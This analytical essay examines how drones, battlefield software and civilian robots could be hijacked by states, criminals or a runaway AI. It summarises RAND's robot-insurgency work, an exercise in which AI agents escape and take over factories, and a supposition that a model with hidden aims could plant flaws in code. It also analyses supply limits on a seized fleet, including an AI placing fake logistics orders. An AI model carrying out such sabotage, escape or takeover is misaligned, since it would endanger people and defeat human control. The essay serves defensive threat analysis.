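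Manufacturers can make the worse outcome less likely by building drones that reject any update without a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the manufacturer's secret key can produce. An intruder then has to steal the key or slip malicious code into an update before the manufacturer signs it. Using many types of drone also helps, because an update built for one type may not run on another. Ukraine fields around 400 types, according to CSIS.

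Cheap shared parts reduce this variety. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") describes a Russian navigation module called Susanin, built around a computer the size of a credit card. Russia uses it in its Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones and could fit it to other weapons. The older Kh-101 cruise missile uses a unit weighing about 20 kilograms for similar work. A flaw in Susanin could affect all three drones.

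### Autonomy on board each drone

In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande distinguish the autonomy of each drone from that of the software that assigns tasks across many drones. Individual drones still have little autonomy. Most need a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, distance or a hill can break. A strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. The Institute for the Study of War finds that even drones with machine learning generally need an operator to identify a target or to retrain the model for new surroundings.

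Russia's V2U is the best-documented exception. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukraine's military intelligence service as saying that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. The drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. UNITED24 Media reports that an operator could also control it manually through a Ukrainian mobile network.

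Some later V2Us lack even that link. In Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov describes at least three that had no modem. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, based on the drones' missing parts, onboard computer and behaviour. It adds that V2Us use visual markings to coordinate in groups. Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising the danger, but investigators can physically check whether a drone has a modem. Without one, nobody can direct the drone after launch, but its absence doesn't show how well the drone chooses targets. People still decide whether to launch it, where to send it and what its software should look for.

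Removing the modem makes a V2U harder to seize as well as to stop. An intruder has no link to hijack in flight and must alter the software or the stored photographs before launch. A piloted drone is less autonomous, but its radio link gives an intruder more opportunities to seize it.

Autonomous drones have already killed people. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found the drone's object-recognition code unencrypted in the wreckage. Reading the code may help Ukraine design decoys, but it doesn't let anyone change the software in other drones.

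Ukraine appears to have done something similar earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test about two years before, in which ten quadcopters with instructions to destroy everything they encountered flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. In both incidents, people deliberately let the drones choose their targets, so neither was a seizure.

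Such drones were still exceptional in late 2026. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that they do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that there could plausibly be hundreds or thousands of them within a few years.

### Software that assigns tasks across many drones

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, began about ten years ago as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines intelligence, planning and mission management, according to *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). Units use it to see where friendly and enemy forces are, keep drones out of each other's way and share live video, which AI helps analyse.

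Soldiers also upload footage of their strikes, and specialists check it. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports 257,264 drone hits in October 2026 (about 8,300 a day), up from about 105,800 in January. The footage helps commanders, engineers and AI systems learn which methods work.

An intruder who took over Delta would not automatically control those drones, because pilots fly them and commanders decide on the strikes. But the intruder could do great harm by misleading these people, for example by marking a Ukrainian position as Russian, or by corrupting the strike records used to train later models. Delta would give an intruder more direct power if software took over the commanders' decisions. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield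 decisions as soon as 2027.

Germany also plans to use Delta. The two countries' defence ministers signed a letter of intent in November 2026. Under it, Germany would not have access to Ukraine's combat data. This protects Ukraine's secrets, but if both armies run the same code, a flaw in one army's copy may also exist in the other's.

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, does less than Delta. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made it a permanent programme and, in effect, the central system in a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the US armed services. But the CSIS paper explains that its designers built it for intelligence and targeting. It gives officers a shared picture of the enemy, but was not built to plan missions or direct thousands of drones. Officers still decide whether to attack what it shows them, as the ground commander did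 at Barisha in 2019.

The US Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet direct any drones, although the headline *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) suggests that it already exists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach a first level of readiness by 1 October. The command needs legislation, but the team's leaders write that the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. Its approved mission is to work with the services and industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable drones, but the mission does not specify how much those drones may decide for themselves.

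The US military services build separate drone software systems, and manufacturers supply control software that works only with their own drones. Bondar and Mande want one system for every service, so that an Army surveillance drone could direct a nearby Navy munition to a target. They also want the Pentagon to regulate such software as a weapon. A common system would fix a military weakness, but it could also give an intruder in one service's network a route to another service's drones. Separate passwords and keys for each service would limit the damage.

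General AI can affect a swarm without connecting to it. In September 2026, Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* reported that Anthropic had identified Russian developers who used its model to write software for an autonomous swarm of strike drones. The swarm's software could be entirely narrow even though a general model wrote it. A model with hidden aims could in principle plant a flaw in such code and exploit it later, so a unit should know who or what wrote its software, as well as which networks it connects to.

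### RAND's argument about robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), applies the shared-software problem to civilian machines. It starts from the millions of self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots already in use, and leaves out robots that states build for war. Intruders may be able to hack the software that runs these machines, and many of the machines may share the same flaw. More capable AI could help an attacker find such a flaw and then direct thousands of machines at once.

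The harm a hijacked robot can do depends on its body. A hacked vacuum cleaner can do little, but a robot that can walk, handle objects and run an advanced AI on its own computer could carry out a wide range of attacks. Vermeer and colleagues warn that such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from a robot insurgency. The attacker could be a hostile state or an AI acting for itself.

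A hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach illustrates the danger. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while hijacked cars block the roads that firefighters need and driverless trains block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity.

The argument depends only partly on general AI. Human hackers could exploit a shared flaw, and an AI in a data centre could steer robots that are too simple to run it themselves. Defenders could stop these remotely steered robots by cutting their connection, but a robot running the AI on board could continue. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when general AI will arrive, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

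Their proposed safeguards include limits on speed and strength, and a ban on wireless signals from unauthorised sources. They also suggest that robots should install updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. That would stop an intruder from changing a robot's software while it worked, but the station would still deliver an update that an intruder had corrupted at the factory. Manufacturers could install each update on a few robots first, although malicious code could lie dormant until the rest had it.

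Another proposal is an encrypted channel that would let people take control of a malfunctioning robot. The channel would make it easier to stop one robot, but an intruder who obtained the keys to many channels could seize a fleet. A physical off switch doesn't have this weakness, though someone has to get close enough to press it.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Language models can already control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. OpenAI did not design the model specifically to move a robot, so the result shows how broad its capability is.

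Specialised models do better on a narrower job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line is much more orderly than a port under attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with smoke, locked gates or guards.

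Current failure rates are weak evidence against a single destructive attack but much stronger evidence against a lasting takeover. If an attacker hijacked 1,000 robots for a three-step task, and each robot had a 61% chance of success at each step, about 227 would finish. That could be more than enough to set fire to a port. Molfar Intelligence Institute similarly argues that the number of Russia's cheap drones would make up for recognition software that was wrong 25% of the time. An AI that needed the same robots to run a power station for a year could not tolerate so many mistakes.

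### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also examined how the US government might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The runs had 50 players in total, with 11 to 14 in each. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the President on national security, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

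In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through networks around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

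The players disagreed about how to respond largely because they disagreed about who was responsible. The table lists the responses they associated with each culprit and adds the possible consequences of a mistake.

| Suspected attacker | Response | Possible cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | War with a country whose help the United States needs to contain an AI |
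| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | Time and information for China, if China was responsible |
| Runaway AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | Exposure of US defences to the real attacker |

A government can't easily prepare to fight China while asking it to help shut down networks. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

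The players also identified capabilities the government lacked or might lack. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an AI model and trace an attack to its source, probably with help from AI companies. They also wanted backup systems for essential services, secure communications, and a channel to China that both countries had set up before any crisis. Some players proposed building physical shutdown switches into the robots. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players could not agree on whether civilians should destroy robots themselves.

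### Why the culprit matters to classification

An enemy state, a criminal group and a runaway AI could all use the same software to hijack the same robots. The attackers' capability and access, and the robots' autonomy, might look identical in all three cases. An engineer who examined a captured robot could learn what it had done without learning who or what had hijacked it. Investigators would still have to identify the attacker even after ruling out a malfunction that merely looked like a seizure.

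The remedy depends on whether a government, criminals or a runaway AI is responsible. Threats may deter a government, and police can arrest criminals, seize their servers and follow their money. A runaway AI may have no known demands and may have copies in many countries, so defenders would have to find and isolate the copies. Threatening the country where it first appeared would achieve little, unless that country could help contain it.

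Investigators could look for ransom demands and check whether the attacks spare one country and whether they continue after police seize a suspect's computers. None of these clues is conclusive, because a state could attack its own systems lightly to avert suspicion, or claim that its AI had escaped. Until the evidence improves, an assessor should give a probability for each of several explanations.

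### What a tabletop exercise can show

The four runs are useful evidence about how to prepare. Players with different backgrounds repeatedly asked who was responsible and which systems the government could shut down, so officials would probably ask the same questions in a real attack. The runs also exposed plans that would conflict, such as cooperating with China while mobilising against it. Officials can work on these problems now, whatever they think of the scenario.

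The exercise can't show how likely the attack is, because the designers decided that the agents would escape and spread. Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough and that an effective response to a runaway AI might be nearly impossible. But they reached this view after learning that the agents had already spread through the world's networks. An exercise in which defenders could catch the agents early might have led to a different conclusion.

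The exercise also can't measure how well the players' ideas would work. They didn't have to shut down a real power station or persuade a real Chinese official, and the agents followed a script instead of reacting to the players. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs, so they can't attribute every difference to the players. They present the results as an initial view and plan further runs with better tools for the players. Those runs could show which tools change the players' decisions, but showing whether the tools stop an AI would require technical tests.

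### Fuel, ammunition, repair and jamming

An AI that seized drones or robots would soon need supplies. Many small strike drones destroy themselves when they attack, so 1,000 of them could make at most 1,000 strikes. At the rate of Ukraine's recorded hits in October 2026, 1,000 strikes would take about three hours. Reusable machines last longer, but somebody has to load them, charge their batteries and replace broken parts.

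Jamming can also limit the AI, depending on how it took control of the drones. If the AI steers them over a radio link, jamming can cut it off as it would a human pilot. If it has changed their onboard software, the drones may keep attacking after they lose the link. Defenders would then have to shoot them down, trap them in nets or wait for their batteries to run out.

Replacing the drones would be harder still. CSIS examined records of 705 AI-related electronic components in Russian drones and found that more than half came from US-based companies. Even a large state with its own arms industry relies on foreign suppliers, so an AI that captured one drone factory would also need a steady supply of parts, materials and electricity.

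Automated logistics would loosen these limits unevenly. Ukraine already uses uncrewed vehicles to carry supplies, so transport may soon need few people. Changing batteries and attaching explosives take more dexterity. If robots changed batteries with the 96% success rate of the factory demonstration, and every failure put a drone out of action, a fleet of 1,000 drones would fall to about 665 after 10 changes and about 130 after 50. If each battery lasted half an hour, 50 changes would amount to about a day of flying. Robots that could repair the failures would keep the fleet going much longer, but they would need maintenance too.

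An AI might overcome some of these limits sooner by placing convincing but illegitimate orders in an army's logistics system. Soldiers might then unknowingly deliver batteries and ammunition to a seized unit. Armies can make this harder by requiring a depot officer to confirm large orders with the receiving commander over a separate channel, and by keeping explosives apart from drones until a person fits them.
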